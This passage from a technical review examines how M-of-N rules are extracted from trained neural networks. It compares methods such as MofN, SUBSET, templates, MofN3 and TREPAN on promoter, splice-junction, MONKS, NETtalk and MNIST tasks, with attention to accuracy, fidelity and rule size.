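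Further evidence is that accuracy drops less from training to test examples for the rules than for the networks, although the drop is still statistically significant. This evidence is weaker because SUBSET's rules also show a smaller drop, yet they are inaccurate on both sets of examples. A method that simplifies a network crudely enough will narrow the gap just by doing worse on the training examples. Towell and Shavlik also cited studies in which researchers pruned a network by removing its unneeded parts and found that it did better on new examples. MofN resembles an extreme form of pruning.

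An experiment from 1991 shows the same pattern in a different kind of network. Towell and colleagues suspected that the splice-junction theory lacked some concepts the network needed, so they added five hidden units that did not come from any rule. Each unit received signals from a run of up to 20 neighbouring positions and sent a signal to only one output. The authors trained and tested the networks on 1,000 sequences with repeated tenfold cross-validation. The extra units made the network and the rules extracted from it more accurate. The rules did worse than the network on training examples and slightly better on test examples, but the authors reported no significance test and gave the error rates only in a chart.

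The rules for the added units were short and fairly stable. The longest of the four printed examples has six antecedents. Of the 20 antecedents in those examples, 14 also appeared in at least six of the other nine rounds of cross-validation. This supports the idea that the rules had captured real regularities, because accidental features would be less likely to recur. However, any two training sets shared 89% of their sequences, which alone would make some accidental features recur.

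None of these tests separates the effect of removing links from the effect of retraining. MofN retrains the biases after it removes links, so the rules have had some training that the original network has not. To find out which step helps, one could retrain only the biases of the original network and compare its accuracy with that of the rules. The later tests on the MONKS problems are also relevant to the overfitting explanation.

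If the explanation is right, the rules are more accurate because they leave out part of what the network learned. This suits a user who wants a good classifier, but someone checking whether the network relies on accidental features of its training data would find few of them in the rules, even though the network still uses them.

### Two problems that suit M-of-N rules

Promoter recognition seems to have an M-of-N structure. A protein can form hydrogen bonds with DNA at several places, and the promoter works if enough of these bonds form. Towell and Shavlik suggested this as one reason MofN did better than the programs that revise rules directly. The other reason they suggested was that a network can adjust rules in very small steps, while a program that adds or deletes whole conditions has to take large ones.

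Ortega showed how well the M-of-N form can work without a network or training. He removed the conformation rules from the original theory and relaxed each of the eight site rules, so that a site with N conditions needed only N − 1 of them, then N − 2, and so on. The table gives the results on all 106 sequences.

| Conditions required at each site | Non-promoters accepted | Promoters rejected | Accuracy |
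|---|---|---|---|
| all N | 0 | 49 | 53.8% |
| N − 1 | 0 | 28 | 73.6% |
| N − 2 | 1 | 6 | 93.4% |
| N − 3 | 16 | 0 | 84.9% |
| N − 4 | 44 | 0 | 58.5% |

If each site could miss up to two letters, the theory was as accurate as the trained systems. Ortega chose the best row after seeing every example, so its 93.4% is an upper limit for this approach and not a fair test result. He also turned this approach into a learning program that used training examples to set one whole number, the number of permitted misses. It averaged 92.5% on unseen sequences with 85 training examples and 88.7% with ten. He then let each site rule have its own threshold and tried all 388,800 combinations. The best classified 97.2% of the sequences correctly, again without separate test data, and randomly chosen combinations averaged 76.5%.

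Results from NEITHER, a successor to EITHER that can use M-of-N rules, support the same conclusion. In Mahoney's comparison, NEITHER did about as well as KBANN on promoters, although it revises rules directly and has no neural network. EITHER, which is limited to conjunctions, did worse than both. The form of the rules is therefore a better explanation than small adjustments for most of MofN's lead on promoters. The promoter results so far also give little reason to prefer extracting M-of-N rules from a network to learning them directly.

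The splice-junction problem is not an independent check on this point. It also concerns DNA sequences, its domain theory already contained an M-of-N condition before training, and both problems' domain theories are too strict. An M-of-N rule corrects this fault very simply, by lowering the number of required conditions without changing the list. Towell and Shavlik noted that KBANN seems to work slightly better with theories that are too strict, and called for tests on a broader range of problems.

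The DNA tests do not show how MofN would perform on problems where particular combinations of conditions matter more than the number of conditions met, or where the starting rules accept too many cases. They also cannot show whether MofN recovers the correct rules, because nobody knew the complete set of correct rules for either problem.

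## Controlled tests on the MONKS problems

Towell and Shavlik also tested MofN on two artificial problems with known solutions to see whether it recovers the correct rules. Each problem has only 432 possible examples, so they could check every one instead of estimating accuracy from a sample. They could also damage the correct rules in a chosen way and see whether training and extraction restored them.

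### Two concepts and 432 robots

The problems come from a comparison of learning programs at a 1991 summer school in Corsendonk Priory in Belgium, which explains their name. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, describe a population of robots with six features:

- a round, square or octagonal head
- a round, square or octagonal body
- a smile or no smile
- a sword, a balloon or a flag in its hand
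- a red, yellow, green or blue jacket
- a tie or no tie

Some of the robots are "monks", and a program has to learn which ones from a sample. In the first problem, a robot is a monk if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. Expressing this condition takes four conjunctive rules, one for each of the three shapes and one for the jacket, with seven antecedents in total.

In the second problem, a robot is a monk if exactly two of its six features have the first value listed above. Conjunctions express this badly. If a monk gains or loses one of these properties, its count becomes three or one and it stops being a monk, so a conjunction that left any property unspecified would admit some robots wrongly. Each conjunction therefore needs all six antecedents, and there are 15 ways to choose the two that are true. The full list has 90 antecedents. Two M-of-N clauses do the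 same work with 12:

monk if at least 2 of {round head, round body, smile, sword, red jacket, tie} and not at least 3 of the same six

C-MLP2LN, another method that extracts rules from networks, does without such clauses and can need many more conditions as a result. Duch (2010) reports in *Logical rules extracted from data* that the method's rules were perfect on both problems. They used 14 elementary conditions for the first and 132 for the second, spread over 16 rules and eight exceptions.

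On the second problem, only four of the 25 programs at the summer school classified all 432 robots correctly after training on 169 examples. Three of these were neural networks. The fourth, AQ17-DCI, is a rule learner that can invent new features, and it invented one that counts how many features have their first value. The 25 programs averaged 76.3%, not far above the 67% that a program would get by calling no robot a monk. On the first problem, which had only 124 training examples, nine of 23 programs were perfect and the average was 88.8%. Each method's own advocates ran it, so these scores are probably close to the best it could do.

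### Damaging the rules and repairing them

Towell and Shavlik wanted to know how many examples it takes to recover the correct rules from a theory that is slightly wrong. They damaged the correct theories in several ways, changing every rule each time:

- They deleted antecedents.
- They added unnecessary antecedents, some of them negated.
- They swapped correct antecedents for unnecessary ones.
- In the first problem only, they negated antecedents, so that the network had to learn the opposite of what the theory claimed.
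- In the second problem only, they changed the required number to "exactly N", with N equal to 1, 3, 4 or 5, or to "N or more", with N from 1 to 5.

This gave five variants of the first problem and 15 of the second. For each variant, KBANN built a network from the damaged theory. The experimenters trained a copy on a small share of the robots until it classified every training example correctly, then extracted one set of rules with MofN and another with SUBSET. They tested the network and both sets of rules on all 432 robots.

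If any of the three made a mistake, the researchers started again with a fresh copy of the untrained network and a slightly larger training set that included all the earlier examples. A trial ended when all three were perfect or when the training set contained every robot. For each of the three, they recorded the size of the smallest training set that gave a perfect score and averaged it over 25 trials.

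### How many examples each method needed

The networks learned their training data in 13 of the 20 variants, and the published charts cover only these. In all but one of these variants, MofN's rules needed fewer examples to become perfect than the network they came from did.

MofN extracted the original four rules in four of the five variants of the first problem. In the fifth, its rules classified every robot correctly but contained several useless antecedents. It also extracted the correct rules in every variant of the second problem that it learned.

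SUBSET's results were erratic. It usually needed more examples than either MofN or the network, but in several variants it needed fewer than the network, and in one it needed fewer than MofN. In one variant of the first problem it never produced a perfect set of rules, although the network reliably learned the concept from 50% of the robots. An exact copy of a perfect network would also be perfect, so SUBSET's rules must not have matched the network exactly. Towell and Shavlik expected SUBSET to do worse than MofN because it is designed to reproduce the network without pruning it.

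They also trained an ordinary network, with random starting weights and one layer of hidden units. It needed 39% of the robots to learn the first problem reliably and 47% to learn the second. In the variant where SUBSET failed, the network built from a damaged theory needed half of the robots, so there starting from the theory was worse than starting from random weights. Ordinary networks sometimes need fewer robots. Thrun and colleagues reported perfect results for backpropagation with 29% on the first problem and 39% on the second, but they used a single fixed training set for each, and another sample of the same size might not have been enough.

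The experiment counts only perfect scores, so it does not show how much more accurate the rules were than the networks. A network that misclassified one of the 432 robots was counted as not yet having learned the concept. This standard favours rules, because a network has to get the combined effect of all its small weights right for every robot, while a rule that has dropped those weights needs only the right list of conditions and the right number that must be true.

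### When the rules are right and the network is wrong

Towell and Shavlik thought these results supported their view that extraction removes accidental features of the training data. Whenever MofN's rules were perfect but the network was not, the network had still classified all its training examples correctly. They attributed its errors on other examples to spurious correlations encoded in low-weight links, which MofN eliminates.

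Removing the links is the more likely cause. Retraining the biases could also have helped, but the network already classified every training example correctly, which left few errors to correct.

A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose the hidden unit for "round head and round body" has a bias of 6 and a link of weight 4 from each of the two properties. Training has also left it with four links of weight 0.6, from the smile, the sword, the green jacket and the tie. If every unit is either fully on or fully off, one strong link and all four weak ones add up to 6.4, which exceeds the bias and switches the unit on by mistake. This happens for four robots that are not monks. Each has all four weakly linked properties and either a round head or a round body, but not both.

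If the training set contains none of these four robots, training does not correct the mistake, and MofN's heuristic test removes the weak links. The extracted rule then correctly requires both a round head and a round body. If the rest of the network is right, the network correctly classifies 428 of the 432 robots and the rules correctly classify all of them.

The gain in accuracy lowers fidelity. Perfect rules disagree with the network on exactly the robots that the network misclassifies, so their fidelity over the whole population equals the network's accuracy, here 99.1%. A reader could learn from the rules what a monk is, but not that this network misclassifies four other robots as monks.

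Any trial that stopped because all three methods were perfect ended with complete fidelity, meaning that the rules gave the same answer as the network for every possible robot. Neither DNA problem could have shown this. But the agreement depended on the network having learned the concept exactly, and MofN and the network could both reach the correct answer without MofN copying the network closely.

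### Theories that the network could not repair

In seven of the 15 variants of the second problem, the network could not learn its training data. Towell and Shavlik left these variants out of the charts and noted that neither extraction method often recovered the concept from such a network. They report failures when the theory swapped even one required antecedent for an unnecessary one, when it required exactly four or five properties, and when it accepted "N or more". Taken literally, this list covers at least eight variants, so either the total or the description must be slightly off.

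The error in the starting theory alone does not explain the failures. The table shows how many of the 432 robots each theory with a changed number classifies correctly before training, calculated from the definitions.

| N | Theory requires exactly N | Theory requires N or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 (46%) | 166 (38%) |
| 2 | 432 (100%), the correct rule | 258 (60%) |
| 3 | 177 (41%) | 116 (27%) |
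| 4 | 241 (56%) | 229 (53%) |
| 5 | 279 (65%) | 278 (64%) |

Towell and Shavlik write that networks recovered from "exactly 1" and "exactly 3", which are right for fewer than half of the robots, but not from "exactly 5", which is right for 65%.

A possible explanation is that backpropagation barely corrects the unit that most needs to change. If KBANN gives each antecedent its usual weight of 4, a unit that computes "at least 3 of 6" has a bias of 10. A robot with two of the properties supplies an input of 8, which falls short by 2. For "at least 5 of 6", the bias is 18 and the shortfall is 10. Backpropagation scales its correction to a hidden unit by the slope of the activation curve, which is about 2,300 times smaller at a shortfall of 10 than at a shortfall of 2.

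The theories with "N or more" may have had a more basic problem. If KBANN turned such a theory into a single output unit with no hidden units, the network could not represent "exactly two". For example, four robots without a red jacket or a tie could differ only in the other four properties. The first has just the round head and round body, the second just the smile and sword, the third all four properties and the fourth none. Only the first two are monks. The net inputs for the first two add up to the same total as those for the last two, so the unit's net input cannot be above its bias for both monks and at or below it for both of the others.

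Towell and Shavlik attributed the failures in general to the networks settling into local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. They were moderately surprised, because none of the damage was severe and they had hoped that a network with a misleading theory would behave like an ordinary one.

Towell wrote in his thesis that tests had shown KBANN to be robust to errors in the initial rules, but the MONKS results qualify this claim. MofN had an advantage over the network in 12 of 13 variants, but those 13 exclude every variant in which the network got stuck, so MofN's success is limited to cases where training worked.

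### Problems that suit the method

The two MONKS problems are close to ideal for MofN. The first needs only conjunctions and a disjunction, and the second is a pair of counting rules, so MofN can express the correct answer to each briefly. The relevant antecedents are also equally important. Towell and Shavlik cited a MONKS problem as a case where the connectionist scientist game's assumption of only two groups of links is useful. The tests therefore provide little evidence about units that need several clusters of different weights, which were common in the promoter network.

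In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer refer to evidence that symbolic descriptions can generalise more robustly, but they restrict the point to "intrinsically symbolic domains". The MONKS problems are such a domain by construction, because each robot's class depends on a rule about six discrete features. If the class had depended on many small influences, deleting the weak links would have removed some of those influences.

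The networks built from theories also started near the solution. Even the damaged theories provided hidden units with roughly the right inputs and weights that were already equal, so MofN had clusters to find. The experiment used the ordinary network only to measure how many examples learning takes without a theory, and did not extract rules from it.

Finally, every training example had the correct label. Thrun and colleagues also set a third problem, with six of its 122 training examples mislabelled, but Towell and Shavlik tested only the first two. On the third, backpropagation scored 93.1%, or 97.2% with weight decay, while several rule learners scored 100%. Wrong labels could cause particular trouble for MofN because a network trained until it fits every example has to memorise the mislabelled ones, and the heuristic test keeps any cluster that makes a difference on even one training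 example. Links that encode a wrong label could therefore end up in the rules.

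## Tests on other networks and with later versions of the method

Towell and Shavlik acknowledged MofN's main limit, which is that the network has to be readable before training starts. Unlike ordinary networks, KBANN's networks meet this requirement. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) reports that Towell tried MofN on ordinary networks in 1991 and did not get small sets of accurate rules.

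Several researchers then tried to extract M-of-N rules from a wider range of networks. Only Craven and Shavlik ran Towell and Shavlik's algorithm, MofN, on new networks, and their test was not fully independent because Shavlik took part in both projects. The others used different algorithms to extract rules of the same form. Their results show what M-of-N rules can do in general, but can neither confirm nor refute the results for MofN.

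### Pulling weights into groups during training

In 1993, Craven and Shavlik trained ordinary networks with soft weight-sharing and then applied MofN to them. Nowlan and Hinton had designed soft weight-sharing to make networks more accurate on new cases. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

cost = λ × error − sum over all weights wᵢ of log(sum over groups j of πⱼ × pⱼ(wᵢ))

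Each group j is a bell curve over the possible values of a weight, with a mean, a width and a share πⱼ of the weights. The term pⱼ(wᵢ) is the height of the curve at wᵢ, so a weight near the centre of a large group gets a small penalty and a weight far from every group gets a large one. The number λ sets the balance between fitting the examples and keeping the weights grouped.

During training, each curve pulls a weight w towards its mean μ with a force of r × (μ − w) / σ², where σ is the curve's width and r is the probability that the weight belongs to the curve's group. Two weights of 3.6 and 4.4 in a group with a mean of 4 therefore move towards each other, unless the training examples push them apart. The means, widths and shares of the curves adjust at the same time. Nowlan and Hinton used one set of curves for the whole network, but MofN needs clusters within each unit, so Craven gave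 every hidden and output unit its own five curves.

Craven tested the combination on promoters and on NETtalk, a problem of pronouncing English words, which he set up with five classes. For each training set, he used cross-validation to choose among networks with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 hidden units. MofN extracts rules for each output unit separately, so rules for two classes can fire on the same word, or no rule can fire. He therefore put the NETtalk classes in a fixed order, used the first matching rule and added a default class.

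| Measure (average over ten test sets) | NETtalk | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy of MofN's rules | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy of C4.5's rules | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Fidelity of MofN's rules | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| Number of rules, MofN | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Number of rules, C4.5 | 233.5 | 23.2 |
| Conditions in all rules, MofN | 661.9 | 119.6 |
| Conditions in all rules, C4.5 | 466.5 | 47.3 |

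MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than C4.5's on both problems. They were less accurate than the networks on both, significantly so on NETtalk. By contrast, rules from knowledge-based networks had been at least as accurate as their networks on new examples.

MofN's rule sets were compact only in the number of rules. On NETtalk, its rules had 38 conditions on average, while C4.5's had two, and MofN used more conditions in total on both problems. It is not obvious whether the 17 or 18 long NETtalk rules from MofN are easier to understand than the over 200 very short rules from C4.5.

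Craven measured fidelity on test examples, which Towell and Shavlik had not done. Because the promoter problem has only two possible answers, we can also calculate from his figures how often the rules repeated the network's mistakes. The network was wrong on 7.9% of sequences and the rules on 11.1%, a total of 19.0%. They gave different answers on 10.7% of sequences, and in each of those cases exactly one of them was wrong. The remaining 8.3% counts the shared mistakes twice, so both were wrong on about 4.2% of sequences. The rules therefore repeated roughly half of the network's mistakes and made new ones on about 7% of sequences.

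To find out how much soft weight-sharing contributed, Craven also ran MofN on networks that he had trained without it. On promoters, the accuracy and size of the rules were essentially the same, which surprised him. On NETtalk, accuracy was 83.1% without soft weight-sharing and 83.0% with it. The rule sets had 724.5 conditions without it and 616.1 with it, a significant saving of 15%. (The main results give 661.9 conditions for the same method, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. The lower one fits the difference of 108 that Craven states.)

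Soft weight-sharing therefore shortened some rules, but extraction was possible without it. This is hard to reconcile with Towell's failure on ordinary networks. Craven's networks may have been easier to describe, because he chose the number of hidden units separately for each training set. Towell may also have had a stricter standard, and might not have called a rule set with over 700 conditions small.

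Craven also says that MofN's clustering step compares the average magnitudes of two clusters, ignoring signs. If the original program did this too, weights of 4 and −4 could share a cluster after all. The earlier unit with a bias of 6, positive links from B, C and D, and a negative link from E would then directly give the rule "at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}". If E were in its own cluster, the simplification step would instead produce two rules, one requiring not E and two of {B, C, D}, the other requiring B, C and D.

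### Fitting a unit to a template

In *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky started from the rules they wanted to find, using templates, which are patterns of weights that correspond exactly to a rule. Their network, RuleNet, learned to turn one string of four symbols into another. Under a typical rule, the first two symbols might change places if the first belongs to one category and the third to another. The network had to learn both the categories and the rules.

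Each rule had a unit that checked its condition. In the simplest template, one or two of the unit's links have the same large weight φ and all the others have a weight of zero. With a bias of 0.5φ, one active link is enough to activate the unit, and with a bias of 1.5φ, both must be active. Training alternated between ordinary learning and replacing the learned weights with the nearest template. Each period of learning lasted 500 to 5,000 passes through the examples. After each replacement, the experimenters added another rule and resumed training, until the rules covered all the examples.

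McMillan and colleagues generated 14 training sets from known rules. In runs that covered all the training examples, RuleNet nearly always recovered the original rules and otherwise found equivalent ones. On four of the sets, it trained on roughly 5% of the possible strings and was right on all the others, while a standard network was right on 7% to 35% of them. They also gave RuleNet 152 sentences in which it had to decide, for instance, whether the subject was acting or being acted on. Six rules covered 97% of these sentences and were right on 84% of 1,307 new ones.

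These results show how much a network can gain when its training favours the kind of rule that produced the data. They provide little evidence about M-of-N rules, because no condition involved more than two categories, which left only "and" and "or" as choices. McMillan and colleagues reported no fidelity figures, but fidelity hardly needs measuring when the extracted rules go back into the network as its weights.

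Alexander and Mozer extended templates to M-of-N rules and applied them after training. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, each input is −1 when false and 1 when true, and the bias b is added to the weighted sum. The template for "at least M of N" gives the same strength p to the N strongest links, keeps their signs, and sets all other weights to zero. Its bias is (1 + N − 2M) × p. The best value of p is:

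p = (sum of the N strongest weights, ignoring signs + (1 + N − 2M) × b) / (N + (1 + N − 2M)²)

The algorithm then adds up the squared differences between the template and the unit, including the bias, and chooses the template with the smallest total. It only needs to try templates whose bias is zero or has the same sign as the unit's. For 20 inputs, that leaves 110 templates out of about 46 billion possible expressions.

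Unit Z from the description of MofN can illustrate the calculation. Changing its inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 halves every weight. The strong links become 3.1, 3.0 and 3.0, the weak ones 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the added bias is 0.4. There are 16 templates to try, including these five:

| Template | Best p | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of the 2 strongest links | 2.17 | 14.91 |
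| 2 of the 3 strongest links | 3.03 | 1.39 |
| 2 of the 4 strongest links | 2.02 | 8.59 |
| 3 of the 5 strongest links | 2.06 | 7.77 |
| 4 of all 7 links | 1.61 | 10.75 |

The closest template is "2 of the 3 strongest", the same rule that MofN extracts for Z. The calculation uses no clusters, training examples or retraining. MofN would have needed twelve rules for the earlier nine-link unit, but that unit lies only 0.14 from the template for "4 of 9".

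Templates do worse on units with two useful levels of weight. The unit with four links of 5.1, three links of 3.5 and a bias of 10.0 is closest to "3 of 7". That rule wrongly stays off for the six of 128 input combinations in which only two of the stronger links are active. MofN describes this unit exactly with three rules. Alexander and Mozer expected Towell and Shavlik's method to be more accurate than theirs, but objected that it takes a lot of computation, depends on a fixed set of training examples, and often leaves weights in its rules.

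Alexander and Mozer tested templates on the three MONKS problems and on three real datasets. The figures below are for examples outside the training data, except on the MONKS problems, where the test sets contain all 432 robots, including those used for training.

| Problem | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| MONKS 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MONKS 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
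| MONKS 3 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Promoters | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Congressional votes | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The networks had no domain theory, so M-of-N rules can describe an ordinary network without much loss of accuracy, at least for some problems. On the second MONKS problem, the rules expressed "exactly two" as "at least two, but not three", as MofN's rules had.

Promoters were the exception. A single rule, "at least 5 of 13" letters at particular positions, replaced the whole network. This rule is far shorter than Towell and Shavlik's nine rules, five of which still had weights. But it was 6.6 percentage points less accurate than the network, so the two disagreed on at least 6.6% of the test sequences. Alexander and Mozer did not measure fidelity directly. Their "extraction error" is the distance between the unit's weights and the template's, and as the unit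 with two levels of weight shows, a small distance does not guarantee identical answers.

### Training links that can only count

Some researchers restricted the weights so tightly during training that extraction required almost no work. Craven's survey of the field includes one such method, by Blasig (1994), which pushes weights towards −6, 0 or 6 and biases towards odd multiples of 3. An M-of-N rule needs these values when every link has a strength of 6, because the threshold then always falls halfway between two possible totals. Once a unit reaches them, its rule can be read off directly.

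In *Extracting M-of-N rules from trained neural networks*, Setiono (2000) got a similar result by changing the links. His algorithm, MofN3, uses inputs of −1 and 1 and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which ranges from −1 to 1, to the weighted input on each link to a hidden unit. A link with weight w delivers tanh(w) when its input is 1 and −tanh(w) when its input is −1. A weight of 3 delivers 0.995 and a weight of 6 delivers 0.99999, so large weights have nearly equal effects even when their sizes differ widely.

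If all the links into a hidden unit have large weights, the unit's total depends almost entirely on how many conditions are true. With five such links, three true conditions give a total of about 3 − 2 = 1 and two give about 2 − 3 = −1, so a threshold of zero produces the rule "at least 3 of 5". Links with small weights would make the count unreliable, since a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.46, but pruning removes links the network does not need. Setiono called extraction from such a network trivial and reported simple and accurate rules, including for datasets with thousands of examples and many attributes.

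In *Learning M-of-N Concepts for Medical Diagnosis Using Neural Networks*, Hayashi, Setiono and Yoshida (2000) studied medical records, which they thought M-of-N concepts might describe best.

MofN3 shares its name and its form of rule with Towell and Shavlik's algorithm, but it does not find clusters or average weights, so its results do not test whether the 1991 steps work. Craven objected to all methods that need special training. If an ordinary network is the best model for a problem, he argued, a readable description of a different network avoids the question. This objection matters more to someone who already has a trained network and wants to know what it does than to someone who has only data and would accept any accurate, readable model.

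### Querying the whole network

By 1996 Craven had stopped extracting rules unit by unit. He gave several reasons in his thesis:

- Hidden units often use intermediate activations, so treating them as on or off misrepresents them. Output units do too when there are several classes, because the network picks the most active one even if none is close to 1.
- A single hidden unit may have no meaning of its own. Ordinary networks often spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts.
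- The number of rules grows with the size of the network. A larger network gets a longer description even if it has learned nothing more complicated.
- The methods offered no controlled way to exchange some fidelity for a shorter description.

All four apply to MofN, though the first two apply less when the network comes from a domain theory. Craven's replacement, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box, using only its outputs for given inputs. Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* how TREPAN builds a decision tree that approximates those outputs.

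TREPAN first replaces the correct answers for the training examples with the network's answers. At each branching point, it generates more examples that satisfy all the earlier tests and uses the network to classify them, until it has at least 1,000 examples. It then builds an M-of-N test the same way ID2-of-3 does.

The tree grows first at the branch where growth could most improve its agreement with the network. A branch's priority is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 20% of cases reach, with 20% disagreement, has a priority of 0.04, so it comes before a branch that 5% of cases reach, with 50% disagreement, which has a priority of 0.025. A branch stops growing when the network almost certainly gives the same answer for every case that reaches it, and the whole tree can have at most 15 tests.

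TREPAN addresses two of the problems with MofN's retraining step. It is designed to match the network's answers, so it does not deliberately correct the network's mistakes, and it can examine combinations of inputs that are missing from the training data.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets: heart disease, a larger set of 468 promoter and non-promoter sequences, protein-coding DNA, and votes in Congress. They measured the size of each tree by counting the symbols in all its tests, with an M-of-N test counting as N symbols.

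| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Symbols, TREPAN | Symbols, ID2-of-3 | Symbols, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 20.8 | 48.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 23.8 | 47.5 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 36.0 | 455.3 | 155.0 |
| Votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.8 | 77.3 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks on every problem, but more accurate than the trees that C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned directly from the data. Its advantage over those trees was significant on every problem except promoters. The advantage probably came from learning from the network's answers, which gave TREPAN as many examples as it needed. The M-of-N form cannot explain it, because ID2-of-3 also uses that form and was more accurate than C4.5 on only two of the four problems.

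M-of-N tests did not consistently make the trees smaller either. TREPAN's trees had fewer symbols than C4.5's only on the protein problem, and about twice as many on promoters. ID2-of-3's trees had the most symbols on every problem. TREPAN's limit of 15 tests, which the other two methods did not have, also helped keep its trees short.

If each problem has two possible answers, then by the same calculation as before, TREPAN's trees repeated about 90% of the network's mistakes on heart disease, 83% on votes, 58% on protein coding and 40% on promoters. The trees would therefore explain a much smaller share of the network's errors on promoters than on heart disease, even though their overall fidelity on the two problems differs by only eight points.

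Craven also applied TREPAN to the networks he had trained for MofN with soft weight-sharing. This is the most direct comparison between the two approaches.

| Measure | NETtalk, MofN | NETtalk, TREPAN | Promoters, MofN | Promoters, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Fidelity | 91.5% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Conditions listed | 661.9 | 71.7 | 119.6 | 119.7 |

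On NETtalk, TREPAN's trees contained about a ninth as many conditions as MofN's rules and matched the network slightly more closely. On promoters, the two methods' descriptions were the same size, but TREPAN's fidelity was significantly higher. Craven concluded that TREPAN was the better algorithm, at least for ordinary networks. He did not compare them on knowledge-based networks, where each of MofN's rules has the advantage of describing a named unit.

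TREPAN's tree describes the network's answers but not how the network computes them, so unlike MofN's rules, it cannot show what a particular hidden unit does. Craven pointed out that one could run TREPAN on a single unit to find out.

### Layer by layer through a convolutional network

In a 2019 workshop paper, Odense and d'Avila Garcez returned to extracting rules for individual units, this time in deep convolutional networks. A convolutional network scans an image with small filters and passes the results through several layers. Critics had argued that concepts in such networks are spread over so many units that rules for single units would be useless. Odense and d'Avila Garcez wanted to measure how far this was true of each layer.

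Their algorithm does not assume that units are nearly on or nearly off. For each unit, it chooses the activation level that best separates the network's answers and counts the unit as true above that level. It chooses a level for each of the unit's inputs in the same way, according to how well it predicts the unit. It then sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every rule of the form "at least M of the N strongest". The best rule has the lowest value of:

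error + β × complexity

The error is the share of test cases in which the rule and the unit disagree, so it directly measures the fidelity of one rule. Complexity runs from 0 to 1, and a higher β favours shorter rules. Sorting by weight is certain to find the best rule if the inputs can take every combination of values, but it may miss that rule if some inputs tend to occur together.

The search was first tested on small networks against CORELS, a program that finds optimal lists of rules. For a network that rates cars, the CORELS rules matched the first layer in 93.4% of cases and the M-of-N rules matched it in 90.3%, at nearly the same complexity. For the second layer, the figures were about 99% and 98.5%. The M-of-N search came close to the optimum even though it considers only one form of rule.

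They also trained an ordinary network with 25 hidden units on the promoter data and tested the rules on 10,000 artificial sequences. CORELS ran out of memory. The M-of-N rules for the hidden layer were right 89% of the time, which may not be enough. If 25 rules each failed independently on 11% of sequences, at least one would fail on about 95% of sequences. Many of those failures might not affect the final answer, but a reader could rarely trust the whole description.

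The main experiments used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The networks had two convolutional layers, a third layer of 128 units and a final layer with one unit per digit. Ordinary training adjusted all the layers together in two of the networks. One used ReLU units in the convolutional layers and the other used tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. In a third network, the experimenters trained the first three layers to reproduce the image, then added and trained the final layer.

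| Layer | ReLU network | Tanh network | Network trained first to reproduce images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | only partly described | similar lowest error, much simpler rules | generally easier to describe than in the other two |
| Third layer, 128 units | poorly described | poorly described, though with simpler rules | better described than in the other two |
| Final layer | short, accurate rules | short, accurate rules | no accurate rules at any complexity |

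Odense and d'Avila Garcez found rules they considered both accurate and readable only in the final layer of the first two networks. They thought the third layer was hard to describe because it has many inputs that matter little individually but a great deal together. The arithmetic of dropped links predicts this weakness, which appears here in networks very different from those Towell and Shavlik built. The tanh units probably had simpler rules because their output levels off, making them behave more like the on-or-off units that MofN assumes.

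The final layer also did well in networks trained on two other sets of images, one of faces and one of clothing.

| Images | Accuracy without a penalty for complexity | Accuracy with a penalty (β = 0.1) | Complexity without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 and 0.024 |
| Digits | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.70 and 0.06 |
| Clothing | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 and 0.06 |

"Accuracy" in this table means agreement with the unit. On digits, the penalty cut complexity from 0.70 to 0.06 and lowered agreement by less than one percentage point, so each output unit seems to depend mainly on a few of its 128 inputs. Elsewhere the paper gives an average error of 0.013% for similar digit rules, but this is presumably a proportion (0.013, or 1.3%), because an error of 0.013% would conflict with the 98.7% in the table.

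The percentages are less impressive than they look. If the unit for "7" is true only for images that the network classifies as a 7, it is false about 90% of the time, so a rule that is always false would agree with it in about 90% of cases. A rule with 98.7% agreement makes about one eighth as many errors as that. This is still a good result, but 98.7% would be more impressive for a unit that is true half the time.

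Odense and d'Avila Garcez also gave each layer's rules inputs from the real network, not from the rules for the layer before, to keep errors from building up and to compare the layers fairly. The results therefore measure how well rules describe each layer separately, not the fidelity of a complete set of rules from image to answer. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggested using M-of-N rules for the final layer only, together with other methods that show what its inputs respond to.

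A preliminary test shows that rules with high fidelity on ordinary images can be a poor guide to a network's behaviour on images designed to fool it. The researchers altered 1,000 digit images just enough to make the network misclassify all of them, and the M-of-N rules classified 376 correctly. The researchers saw this as a possible defence against such attacks, and it is good news for someone who wants a robust classifier. But it also means that the rules disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of these images.

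### Recent work on units that are rules already

Some recent work avoids extraction by studying networks whose units have an exact logical interpretation. In the Boolean networks in Wurm's 2025 paper, every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1. Each unit compares the number of active positive links with the number of active negative ones, so it is already an M-of-N rule.

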